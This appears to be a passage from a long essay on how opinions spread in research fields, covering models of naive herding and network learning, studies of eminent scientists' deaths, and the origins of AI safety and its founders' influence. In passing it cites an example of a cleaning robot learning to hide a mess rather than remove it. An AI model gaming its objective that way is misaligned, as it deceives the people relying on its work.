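|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | +1 | +1 (73%) | +1 (73%) |
| Second | −0.5 | +0.5 (62%) | +0.5 (62%) |
| Third | −0.5 | +1 (73%) | 0 (50%) |
| Fourth | −0.5 | +2 (88%) | −0.5 (38%) |

The fourth person ends up more confident than the founder, even though all the new evidence since the founder spoke points the other way. A fifth person with the same signal of −0.5 would reach +4, or 98 percent, when the correct answer is 27 percent. None of these people would think they were deferring, since each took their own evidence into account.

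The order of speaking strongly affects the final estimate. If the founder speaks last instead of first, the same four signals give the fourth person log-odds of −2.5, or a probability of 8 percent.

People who reason correctly can also be wrong, but they rarely become sure of a wrong answer. If they start at even odds, the chance that they become 99 percent confident of a false answer is at most 1 in 99. This limit doesn't apply to naive people. In simulations by Eyster and Rabin, where signals ranged from nearly worthless to nearly conclusive, the tenth naive person gave the true answer a probability of 5 percent or less in about 11 percent of runs, compared with 0.2 percent for people who reasoned correctly.

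Suppose a long line of naive people all give a claim a probability above 90 percent, but none of them ever reaches 99 percent. Then the claim is probably false. Adding up that much agreement should have made them almost certain, so only their private evidence can have held them back.

Taken literally, the model is absurd, because the hundredth person would count the founder's signal about 3 × 10²⁹ times. Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that such an extreme simplification will inevitably get some important things wrong. The doubling depends on the assumptions that everyone hears everyone else and that nobody makes any correction, so both are worth relaxing.

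### When more contact makes error likelier

*Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) models people who each hear only some of the earlier opinions. The weight of the founder's signal in a later person's opinion then equals the number of routes by which it can reach them. In the example above, it reaches the fourth person by four routes: directly, through the second person, through the third, and through the second and then the third. If the third person had never heard the second, there would be three routes.

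A member's influence on a later person is the share of all routes to that person that start with the member. Dasaratha and He proved that, as long as later members stay connected to early ones, a naive group learns the truth in the long run only if every member's influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Influence doesn't shrink this way in almost any realistic network, because early speakers have so many successors to pass their opinions on.

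They could also calculate how often such a group ends up certain of the wrong answer. Let each person give every earlier opinion a weight q between 0 and 1, which stands in for the chance of hearing it. If the private signals are normally distributed with standard deviation σ around +1 or −1, depending on the truth, the probability of lasting error is

Φ(−(1/σ) √((q + 2)/q))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The founder's permanent share of the total weight works out at q/(1 + q). With σ = 2, a person working alone would be right 69 percent of the time, and the results are as follows.

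| Weight on each earlier opinion (q) | Founder's permanent share | Chance of lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 43% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% |

Denser contact among members makes error more likely. When contact is sparse, early members form their opinions mostly alone, so the group gathers a good deal of independent evidence before it settles on a view, but it also learns more slowly.

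The same mathematics gives some support for separate research groups. For a fixed amount of contact, a community of two groups is less likely to err if more of the contact takes place within each group. But if people can only say yes or no, without saying how sure they are, two partly separate groups can settle on opposite answers and keep them.

In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2019) tested the main prediction on 1,040 people recruited online. Participants guessed in sequences of 40 whether a hidden answer was left or right, and earned 25 cents for a correct guess. Each person saw a noisy private number and some of the earlier guesses. In 130 of the sequences, people had a 25 percent chance of seeing any given earlier guess, and in another 130 the chance was 75 percent.

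Dasaratha and He had registered in advance that they would compare the accuracy of the last eight people in each sequence between sparse and dense networks. Anyone who relied only on their private number could expect to be right 69.2 percent of the time. The last eight beat this by 8.7 percentage points in the sparse networks and by 4.1 points in the dense ones, and a gap that size between the networks would arise by chance about one time in forty. People who reasoned perfectly would have been right about 97 percent of the time in the dense networks, so both groups failed to use most of what their predecessors knew.

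Averaged over all 40 positions, the two kinds of network did about equally well, because early participants gained from seeing more guesses. That fits the naive model, in which the harm builds up over time. Stronger evidence comes from a follow-up experiment in which the first 32 people saw nobody else's guesses, so the guesses they passed on were independent. People who saw more of these guesses did better, with 72.5 percent correct against 68.2 percent for those who saw fewer. Since seeing more guesses did no harm when the guesses were independent, double counting is the most likely cause of the harm in the original experiment.

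The participants still followed others much less than the naive model predicts, going against their own private number only 37 percent as often.

### Averaging instead of adding

An older model gives a more hopeful picture. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members each start with an estimate of some number and then repeatedly replace it with a weighted average of the estimates around them, usually including their own. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, each person's weights add up to one, and the whole list of estimates p changes according to

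p(t) = T p(t − 1)

Under mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same number, a weighted average of their starting estimates. A person's weight in this average is their influence, which depends on who listens to them and how influential those listeners are. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) proved that the final estimate of such a crowd converges to the truth as the crowd grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. They assumed that the starting estimates are independent and unbiased.

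The condition resembles the one for naive herding but is far easier to meet. Because the weights add up to one, hearing the founder's estimate by ten routes cannot push anyone past it, whereas the naive herders in the worked example went well past theirs. Dasaratha and He found that the group learns the truth if each person spreads a total weight of exactly one evenly over their predecessors and adds their own signal. If the total is above one, lasting error becomes possible, and it becomes more likely as the total rises.

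A founder can still distort the consensus of a group whose members average one another's opinions. Suppose every member puts 10 percent of their weight on the founder and spreads the other 90 percent over the members. If the founder listens in the same way, the founder's first estimate makes up 10 percent of the final consensus, whether the field has fifty members or fifty thousand. If the founder instead keeps 90 percent of the weight on their own view, their share rises to 50 percent, though nobody else has changed how they listen. If the founder never updates, the share is 100 percent. *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021) points out that in any finite connected group, a single member who never updates eventually brings everyone else to the same opinion.

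One proposed remedy is for each person to keep their own estimate if it is within a small distance of their neighbours' average, and otherwise to move it only far enough to come within that distance. In large networks where nobody has very many contacts, and where the number of people within reach doesn't grow too fast with each step, this confines the damage from a stubborn member to the people nearby.

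DeGroot assumed that everyone has an estimate before discussion begins, which describes a new field poorly. Most people had no view about CFCs and ozone until somebody raised the question with them. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, by Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, changed the model so that only a few people start with an opinion. A person's influence is then roughly proportional to the number of uninformed people who first hear of the matter through them. By this measure, founders have about as much influence as anyone could, even if nobody thinks them especially wise.

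A founder's extra influence can be harmless, or even useful, when the founder knows more than others, but the helpful amount is smaller than one might expect. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) showed in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* that averaging improves a group's estimate if it gives somewhat more weight to the more accurate members, and worsens it if it favours the less accurate. The best weights are proportional to accuracy, measured as one over the variance of a person's error. In a field of 100 where the founder's typical error is half of everyone else's, the founder's ideal weight is about 4 percent. Above roughly 7 percent, the group would do better to count everyone equally, and at 50 percent the group's typical error is more than two and a half times what it would be with equal weights.

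### What people do in experiments

Experimenters can test whether people add or average, and how well they allow for repetition. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015) designed a task that needs only arithmetic. Each of 168 students in London privately received a number, the difference between heads and tails in 100 simulated coin flips. They had to state the sum of all the numbers so far, including their own, and they earned more the closer they came.

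In one version, students took turns. The right method was to add one's own number to the last person's answer, and about 75 percent of students did this. Most of the others erred towards double counting. The errors did little damage overall. Students earned 76 percent of the maximum, compared with the 71 percent they would have earned by ignoring each other.

In the other version, four students moved at the same time. Each student in the second round correctly adds up the four first-round numbers. A student in the third round sees four answers that all contain the same first-round numbers, so the student has to add up the second-round answers and then subtract three times the first-round total. Only about a third of students in that round subtracted anything. Later answers became far too extreme, and on average students would have earned substantially more by ignoring everybody else. Two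 students worked out the correct rule for the sixth round, which involves multiplying the first answers by 81, but they did poorly because the students before them had not followed the rule.

A research field is much more like the second version than the first, since many people work at once and draw on the same predecessors. But adding up coin flips isn't much like judging a danger. Eyster and colleagues acknowledge that people might be better at spotting repetition in ordinary life, or might be worse at it because the experiment made the logic obvious.

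Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, used more natural material, giving 240 people invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four favourable articles, each citing a different expert, and one unfavourable article. A second group read the same mix, but all four favourable articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, confidence was 15 points higher in the first group than in the third, and 13 points higher in the second group than in the third. The 2-point difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant.

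Most readers could say afterwards which experts the articles had cited, and the result was the same among those who made no mistakes, so they had not simply missed the repetition. Their behaviour could still be reasonable, because four journalists who all choose the same expert may have good grounds for it, as may many researchers who cite the same founder. Yousif and colleagues tested this by replacing the articles with essays by students who could not have checked their source, and the gap was still only 1 point.

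Later work found that people do eventually discount repetition, though they don't go back and remove the weight they gave it at first. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, suspected that four articles were too few to make people wary, so they showed participants up to ten social media posts about genetically modified crops. Over the first few posts, confidence rose by about the same amount whether the posts cited one expert or several. After that, it kept rising for people who saw new experts and levelled off for people who kept seeing the same one. People also differ widely. In earlier work that Connor Desai and colleagues review, only 23 percent of participants consistently found independent agreement more persuasive.

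Some experiments contradict the naive model. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021) had people state their beliefs about the value of a good, one after another. Their behaviour fit a model in which people trust their own private evidence too much, but not one in which they neglect repetition. In *Non-Bayesian Updating in a Social Learning Experiment*, De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018) similarly found that people gave their private evidence the right weight when it agreed with what they had inferred from the person before them, and too much when it disagreed.

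Trusting oneself too much offers some protection against a founder's mistake, because contrary evidence keeps entering the discussion. But Eyster and Rabin argue that, in the long run, how people weigh their own evidence against everyone else's matters less than how they weigh early opinions against later ones. A stubborn researcher can still count the founder's opinion five times among the people they do listen to.

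My reading of all this would be misplaced certainty if it were a single number, but the pattern is fairly clear.

### How many opinions is a survey worth?

An outsider who reads a survey faces the same problem from the other side, and a short formula shows how large it can be. Suppose n people each give an estimate, their errors all have the same variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then

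σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, the average of m people would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions, meaning how many independent people would do as well as the n related ones:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

One survey of AI safety leaders had 59 respondents. If the correlation r between their opinions were 0.3, they would count as 59/18.4, or about three, independent opinions. Nobody has measured r for that group, so the figure is only an illustration, but even a small correlation greatly reduces the count.

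| Correlation of errors (r) | 59 people count as | 1,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 37 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number never rises above 1/r, however many people answer, so a larger survey of the same field adds very little once r is more than about 0.1.

An analyst cannot estimate r from the survey alone, because r is the correlation between people's errors, and nobody knows the errors until the true answer is known. The spread of the answers doesn't help, because an error that everyone shares moves all the answers together and leaves the spread unchanged. With 59 people and r = 0.3, the usual margin of error calculated from the spread would be about five times too small.

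Even perfect reasoning cannot always correct for this. Suppose a hundred researchers each combine their own signal with the founder's, and an outsider sees their opinions but not the founder's signal. Averaging the opinions removes nearly all of the researchers' private errors but leaves the founder's untouched. *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) showed that any number of such opinions is worth less than four independent signals. A hundred are worth 3.96, although the researchers and the founder hold 101 signals in total. The formula above gives the same result. Each pair of opinions has half its content in common, so r is 0.5, and the hundred count as 1.98 independent opinions containing two signals each.

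An outsider who learns the founder's signal can recover all the information by adding up the hundred opinions and subtracting that signal 99 times. Dasaratha and He found much the same for a field that renews itself in generations. When newcomers see only the previous generation's opinions, and everyone's contacts overlap to the same degree, each generation eventually adds no more than two signals' worth of knowledge, regardless of its size. Almost all of this loss disappears if senior members tell newcomers what their own private evidence was, separately from what they concluded after listening to others.

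### Where a real field differs

Researchers exchange arguments as well as probabilities, and a repeated argument is easier to recognise than a repeated number. A newcomer who hears the same argument from five people can usually tell that it is one argument, and may also find a mistake in it. In the worked example, people could only weigh contrary evidence against the founder's signal. But if the third person had shown that the signal was based on an error, everyone could have dropped it, and the three remaining signals would have given an answer of 18 percent.

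People can avoid counting one opinion many times only while they remember where their beliefs came from. Dasaratha and He think that people can keep track of sources in small, close-knit communities, but much less well when they are scattered across places and years. A successful field starts out small and close-knit and becomes scattered as it grows. By then, many members will have a general sense that serious people are worried, but won't be able to say how many separate reasons there are for that worry.

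A shared argument can also make people's errors more alike, even when nobody defers to anyone or counts anything twice. If a hundred people independently read the founder's argument, check it carefully and miss the same subtle flaw, their errors are highly correlated and the effective number of opinions is small.

Groups can go wrong even when their members can change their minds as new evidence arrives, as real people can. Most people in these models speak only once, but Eyster and Rabin considered three people who take turns indefinitely and receive a new signal each time. Any one of them would eventually learn the truth alone, but if they listen to each other naively, they can all become certain of the wrong answer.

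In the models, the first speaker is also a random draw, equally likely to err in either direction. Founders are probably more worried than most people, so counting their opinion too often is more likely to push a field towards alarm. But a founder who knows more than the newcomers deserves some of the extra weight. Collecting people's estimates before they discuss them would limit the double counting, though it could not remove the influence of books they had all read.

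## Can leading figures make a field settle too early?

Naive herding happens when people count the same opinion more than once. A field can also settle too early without this mistake, because researchers who think they know the answer stop collecting the evidence that could correct them. A leading figure may add to this without persuading anyone, if people with different ideas choose to work on something else rather than compete.

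The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Researchers testing this on major scientific revolutions have found little evidence that established scientists accept the new theory more slowly than beginners do. The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied ordinary research instead. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), they asked whether the death of a leading scientist changes who works on that scientist's subject.

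### When an eminent scientist dies

The economists started with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, who qualified by having large grants, many citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these "stars", 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61. About half died after a long illness and about two-fifths suddenly.

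The economists defined each star's subfields by topic, because using citations or co-authorship would have built the star's influence into the definition. They started with each paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last-named author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. They then found papers on similar topics with a tool in PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, which compares titles, abstracts and the subject keywords that professional indexers assign. Each set of related papers counted as one subfield. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was the last-named author on twelve papers in that period, so he had twelve subfields. One of those papers, on how yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields, which averaged 76 papers each by the year of the star's death.

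Research on a narrow topic tends to grow and then decline, so comparing a subfield before and after a star's death would be misleading on its own. For each of the dead stars' papers, the economists looked for papers in the same journal and year whose last author was a living star of about the same age, with similar numbers of co-authors and citations. They used the same PubMed tool to find 31,142 comparison subfields, with an average of 77 papers each. The two groups of subfields had followed similar trends before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused the difference that appeared afterwards.

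After a star died, papers by the star's former collaborators, not counting the star's own, fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15 percent. Because collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, they wrote about two fewer for every hundred, while everyone else wrote about eight more. The total rose by about 5 percent, which could be chance. Both changes grew over the following years, and research grants followed a similar pattern.

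Most of the additional papers were influential. The table sorts non-collaborators' papers by how often later researchers cited them, compared with all medical papers from the same year.

| Citation rank of the paper | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | +38% |
| Next 4% | +26% |
| Next 20% | +13% |
| Next 25% | +3% |
| Next 25% | +1% |
| Bottom 25% | −3% |

Only the changes in the top three rows are statistically significant.

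Most of the new authors came from outside the subfield rather than from among the star's old rivals. They worked on the subfield's central questions but used recent ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14 percent, while the number that cited its literature did not increase. However, the newcomers rarely overturned the subfield's existing beliefs. They also published no more in total than before, so their new papers at least partly replaced work they would have done on other subjects.

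### What kept outsiders away?

The stars can't have done much to block outsiders by rejecting their papers and grant applications. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on a panel that judged NIH grant applications, and only three others edited a journal.

The star's reputation seems to have mattered more. When the star had more citations than the median, papers by non-collaborators rose 13 percent after the death. For the other stars, they rose about 4 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. Azoulay and colleagues infer that the prospect of challenging such an eminent person was enough to discourage outsiders.

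Competition alone doesn't easily explain why outsiders stayed away until the star was gone. A brilliant scientist with a large laboratory will often solve the best problems first, so a sensible outsider might choose other problems and return later, even if nobody was keeping good ideas out. But the largest increases in outsiders' work came in subfields where the star's own research had been losing momentum, and where the star should have been easier to compete with.

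Collaborators may also have kept outsiders away after the star died. For the more eminent stars, the economists compared subfields that scored low on six measures of how closed they were with subfields that scored high. The table shows how much the number of papers by non-collaborators rose after the death.

| Measure | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the subfield's papers to one another | 22% | 7% |
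| Share of references that stay within the subfield | 17% | 10% |
| Tendency of co-authors to form tight groups | 14% | 7% |
| Star's collaborators on NIH grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | 16% | 9% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

Editorials are only a rough sign of who edits journals. All six comparisons point the same way, but several of the differences could be due to chance. The correlations also may not be causal, since closed subfields may differ from open ones in many other ways. The striking figure for grant panels comes from only 9 percent of the subfields. Still, the pattern fits an invisible college that survives the death of the person at its centre. If so, both kinds of barrier are present. The stars had almost no direct control over journals and grants, but some of their collaborators did, and a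 group of researchers who shared methods and wrote papers together may have been hard to join even without that control.

Most of the overall effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the effect was small and uncertain for the oldest. This fits poorly with Planck's version, in which older scientists hold back new ideas.

In a 2018 draft, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". They suggested limiting how much funding one laboratory can receive and giving first-time applicants extra credit. In the published version, they dropped the conclusion and the suggestions, and called the implications for society ambiguous. The stars had done a great deal of valuable work, and some of the newcomers later became stars. Azoulay told the American Economic Association that the contributors who are blocked today will later block others.

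### How a well-informed group can drop the better method

These results don't show whether the subfields had been wrong about anything. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model devised by two economists to study how a group of careful researchers can settle on the worse of two methods.

Suppose doctors can choose between two drugs. Everyone knows that the old one works 50 percent of the time. The new one works 50.1 percent of the time, but as far as the doctors know, the figure could equally be 49.9 percent. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug they currently think is better and shares the results with certain colleagues. The doctors then update their beliefs correctly on all the results they have seen. If s of 1,000 patients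 recover on the new drug, the log-odds that it is the better one change by

(2s − 1,000) × ln(0.501/0.499) ≈ 0.004 × (2s − 1,000)

So a batch with 480 recoveries lowers the log-odds by 0.16. Even though the new drug is better, about 46 percent of batches count against it.

The doctors can only learn about the new drug while somebody prescribes it. If everyone's confidence in it falls below 50 percent, they all return to the old drug. The old drug's success rate is already known, so further results can't change their minds. This can happen even though nobody has double counted evidence or deferred to anyone, and each doctor has chosen the drug that looked better on the evidence at the time.

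Contact between the doctors affects how easily this happens. Suppose ten doctors are all trying the new drug, and one of them is 60 percent confident in it. If all ten share their results, this doctor sees results for 10,000 patients in a round, and the chance that a single unlucky round pushes the doctor's confidence below 50 percent is about 11 percent. Any colleague with the same confidence or less will give up on the drug at the same moment, because they have all seen the same results. If the ten instead form a ring, in which each doctor hears only from two neighbours, the chance falls to about 2.5 percent. Doctors on the far side of the ring have seen results from different patients and may well continue, and their later results can persuade the others to try the drug again.

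In Zollman's simulations, the ring found the better method more often than the fully connected group, but took longer. A wheel, a ring plus one person at the hub who exchanges results with everybody, fell between the two in both speed and reliability. Adding a well-connected central figure therefore made the ring faster but less reliable, even though that person had no special authority and reported honestly.

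Disagreement helps the group as long as it eventually ends. Somebody needs to keep testing the unpopular method for long enough to find out whether it works. In a later version of the model, strong initial opinions protected well-connected groups in the same way. But when the researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, more groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

The history of stomach ulcers looks a lot like this. In the early 1950s doctors were considering two explanations, excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, published a study of tissue from more than 1,000 patients and reported finding no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then gave up on the bacterial explanation, but Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently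 with great success, but he could not get his results published and was eventually fined. In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach. He and Barry Marshall later shared a Nobel prize for showing that the bacteria cause most ulcers.

Researchers had reasonable grounds for trusting Palmer's study. It was more thorough than the scattered reports that contradicted it, and acid-reducing drugs did relieve the symptoms. But once few people were looking for bacteria, the bacteria were unlikely to be found. This case, too, was chosen with hindsight, so it can't show how often fields make this mistake.

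### How often would this matter?

Zollman had chosen two methods that are extremely hard to tell apart. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) ran the model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*). With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new method worked 51 percent of the time, and it had disappeared at 52.5 percent.

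A larger group also had less to gain from limiting contact. With 100 researchers and the original success rate of 50.1 percent, the fully connected group found the better method in 99.12 percent of runs, and the ring found it in every run. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group, a delay few fields would accept to avoid an error that occurs in less than 1 percent of runs.

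Less contact among researchers therefore helps only when the group is small, each round brings little data, and the two methods are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that even then, hiding good data from researchers is a strange way to deal with having too little of it. They would rather share all the data and either have some researchers keep testing the less popular method or require the field to collect a minimum amount of data before it drops a theory.

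Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that the value of diversity depends on how difficult the problem is. The review also lists several laboratory experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when members knew less about each other's attempts. So the effect is probably real for some hard problems, but nobody knows how many research fields resemble the model closely enough for it to matter.

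Limiting contact could backfire if a leading figure argues for one view whatever the evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a related model by Holman and Bruner in which some members only want to sway the community and better-connected groups do better. An isolated researcher who hears mostly from a biased founder has fewer honest results to compare with the founder's.

A young field that studies a catastrophe meets some of the conditions for the effect, since it has few people and little data. A mistake is also more serious there than in the model, where the difference between two methods' success rates determines both how hard they are to tell apart and how much the choice matters. If one drug works 50 percent of the time and the other 50.1 percent, a group that settles on the wrong one loses only one recovery per thousand patients. In a field that studies risk, two views can be very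 hard to tell apart and still call for completely different actions. A decade without a catastrophe does little to distinguish a 10 percent risk per century from a 1 percent risk, but governments would have reason to respond quite differently to the two.

### The case for early leadership

In a new field with no leaders, researchers may each define and measure the danger differently, which makes it hard for them to build on each other's work or notice when they disagree. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping may be useful at this stage, because shared assumptions and methods let results accumulate. The prospect of shaping a field may also encourage people to take the risk of starting one.

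Leaders can also make a field act quickly. Berg's letter on recombinant DNA stopped the experiments it named almost everywhere within months. Waiting for every laboratory to reach its own conclusion would probably have taken years. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, a review of the modelling work, warns that mechanisms that maintain a diversity of views can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

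Early leadership seems most valuable when it gives a field common questions, definitions and standards of evidence, and most dangerous when it also supplies the answers. The two are harder to separate in practice, since a founder's choice of questions usually reflects what the founder already believes. But a field can benefit from shared methods without everyone sharing the founder's estimate of the risk. Common methods are most needed when a field is new, whereas an assumption that nobody has tested for twenty years is more likely to be harming the field. NIH's experience with its DNA guidelines suggests that founders should decide early how others can revise their rules.

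### From publications to beliefs about risk

The study of scientists' deaths is the best evidence here that leading figures affect who enters a field, but it measured papers, grants and citations, not beliefs. An outsider who publishes in a subfield after its leading scientist dies may agree with that scientist about everything important. A subfield's beliefs could also change completely while the same people kept publishing in it. So we can't infer from the 8.6 percent figure how far a founder shifts a field's estimate of a danger, or even in which direction.

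The setting was also unusually favourable to newcomers. US medical schools alone employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so many qualified people nearby could move in when a star died. People who consider the danger negligible may never want to enter a field that studies a possible catastrophe, even after the founder has gone. Direct control could also matter more in fields that depend on a few funders, as AI safety has done, than it did for the 452 stars.

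A newcomer to the life sciences can also win over a star scientist's admirers with a technique that works, but someone who thinks a field's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is ten times too high can't demonstrate it in a comparable way.

Zollman's model applies better to what such a field works on than to how it estimates the risk. Researchers who compare two ways of detecting deception in AI systems can count successes, as the doctors in the model count recoveries, and could abandon the better method after a few unlucky tests. Researchers who estimate the probability of catastrophe have no such results to count. A field could therefore keep a mistaken estimate for a long time, even if its members shared all their data and kept testing unpopular methods.

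## Who founded AI safety, and how did their ideas spread?

People were warning that machines might take control from humans about fifty years before anyone made a career of preventing it. The field of AI safety grew out of a small group who met online in the 1990s and 2000s. An outsider may now hear the same worry from a member of that group, a young researcher at an AI company and a famous computer scientist, and needs to know how many of them reached it independently.

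### Warnings before there was a field

In a 1951 talk, the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon overtake people and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He mentioned that Samuel Butler had described this in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces today's concern about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster, to early cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that if a machine acts too fast for people to stop it, they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted. AI researchers now call this the alignment problem.

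In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, and so on, in what he called an intelligence explosion. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the human era would end soon afterwards.

These four warnings were not all independent, and probably amount to about two separate ones. Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, Vinge quoted Good, and Eliezer Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager. Wiener's warning is the most likely to have had a separate origin. He had met Turing, but his argument was about giving machines badly chosen purposes, which can cause trouble even if they never become cleverer than people.

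### The founders and their successors

Yudkowsky at first drew the opposite conclusion from Vinge and wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to help build it. He soon decided that such a machine would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to safety. This counts slightly in his favour, because he gave up a hope he had held strongly.

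Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He and Yudkowsky had both belonged to a mailing list for people who hoped technology would free humans from their biological limits. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited a book on global catastrophes that included Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also drew on Yudkowsky's work. Their agreement that AI is dangerous is therefore weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

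Much of the early discussion took place on blogs, first Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's most prominent researchers say that his writing, including his long Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to join the field.

The field became much more professional in 2014 and 2015. *Superintelligence* reached readers such as Elon Musk. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity, brought AI researchers and the worried outsiders together in Puerto Rico, and Musk then gave it $10 million for research grants. In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described accidents that engineers could study, such as a cleaning robot learning to hide a mess instead of removing it. They argued that researchers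 could make progress on such problems without discussing extreme scenarios, so a machine learning researcher could now work on safety without accepting Yudkowsky's claims about extinction.

Even so, the field was still small. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described it as a nascent community without its own conference.

The people who followed the founders didn't form a single school. Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR, a group that tests advanced AI models, began as a project. Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic. A personal sketch of the field in *aog's Shortform* describes two especially influential "scenes". One, around MIRI and LessWrong, thinks catastrophe is likely and wants to pause or stop AI development. The other, around METR, Anthropic and the research group Redwood, works on practical safety techniques. Many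 of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) criticised MIRI. But the interviewer approached only people who already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews show disagreement with a founder's institute only among people who share its basic concern.

The founders also influenced people who wanted to build the technology. The philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and is now one of its harshest critics, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came directly out of it. Computer scientists were aiming at human-level AI in the 1950s, so Torres seems to go too far in thinking that almost nobody would be talking about it today without the movement's ideas. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start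 the company. But the two men drew very different conclusions about what to do, so the founders seem to have been better at convincing people that superintelligence would matter enormously than at passing on their view of how to respond.

### Did anyone reach the same worry alone?

Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the most important candidates. All three were eminent AI researchers before they spoke publicly about catastrophe, and none owed his career to the founders. But they had all come across the founders' ideas, directly or through someone else, before they became seriously worried.

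| Researcher | Earlier contact with the ideas | What changed, by their own account |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Cited Yudkowsky in the 2010 edition of his textbook | By 2013, thinking about what would happen if AI research succeeded |
| Hinton | Discussed the danger with Bostrom in 2015 | In early 2023, signs that digital systems might learn better than brains |
| Bengio | Had read Russell's 2019 book on the subject | In the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, how capable it was |

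Russell had worried the longest. In the first edition of their textbook (1995), he and Peter Norvig included a section on what would happen if AI succeeded, but they reached no firm conclusion. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalled that by 2010 the people worrying about superhuman AI were mostly outside mainstream research. He also based his proposal on Wiener's point about purposes. Russell therefore seems to have come to the question on his own and developed his answer with help from older and newer writers.

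When Bostrom questioned him in 2015, Hinton thought human-level AI was unlikely before 2070. In 2023, after trying to make computers learn more like brains, he began to suspect that brains were the inferior design. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share all of it, which people cannot do. Hinton was also impressed that a Google model could explain why a joke was funny. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

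Hinton heard the argument from Bostrom but only became alarmed later, and Bengio has described a similar delay. New evidence about what AI systems could do seems to have persuaded them both. This counts against the view that they simply deferred to the founders, whom they had little reason to regard as authorities on neural networks.

Their views are still not three fully independent judgments. Hinton and Bengio were persuaded by evidence from the same generation of language models, which mainly showed that powerful AI might arrive sooner. To conclude that it could cause a catastrophe, they also needed a reason to think people would lose control of it, and the arguments they now give for that closely resemble Bostrom's. They may have reached these arguments independently, but we can't tell from their public statements.

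Yann LeCun saw the same systems and was not persuaded. He had been a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. If researchers got their beliefs from their mentors, LeCun should have been among the easiest people for Hinton to convince.

### Were the early members good or lucky?

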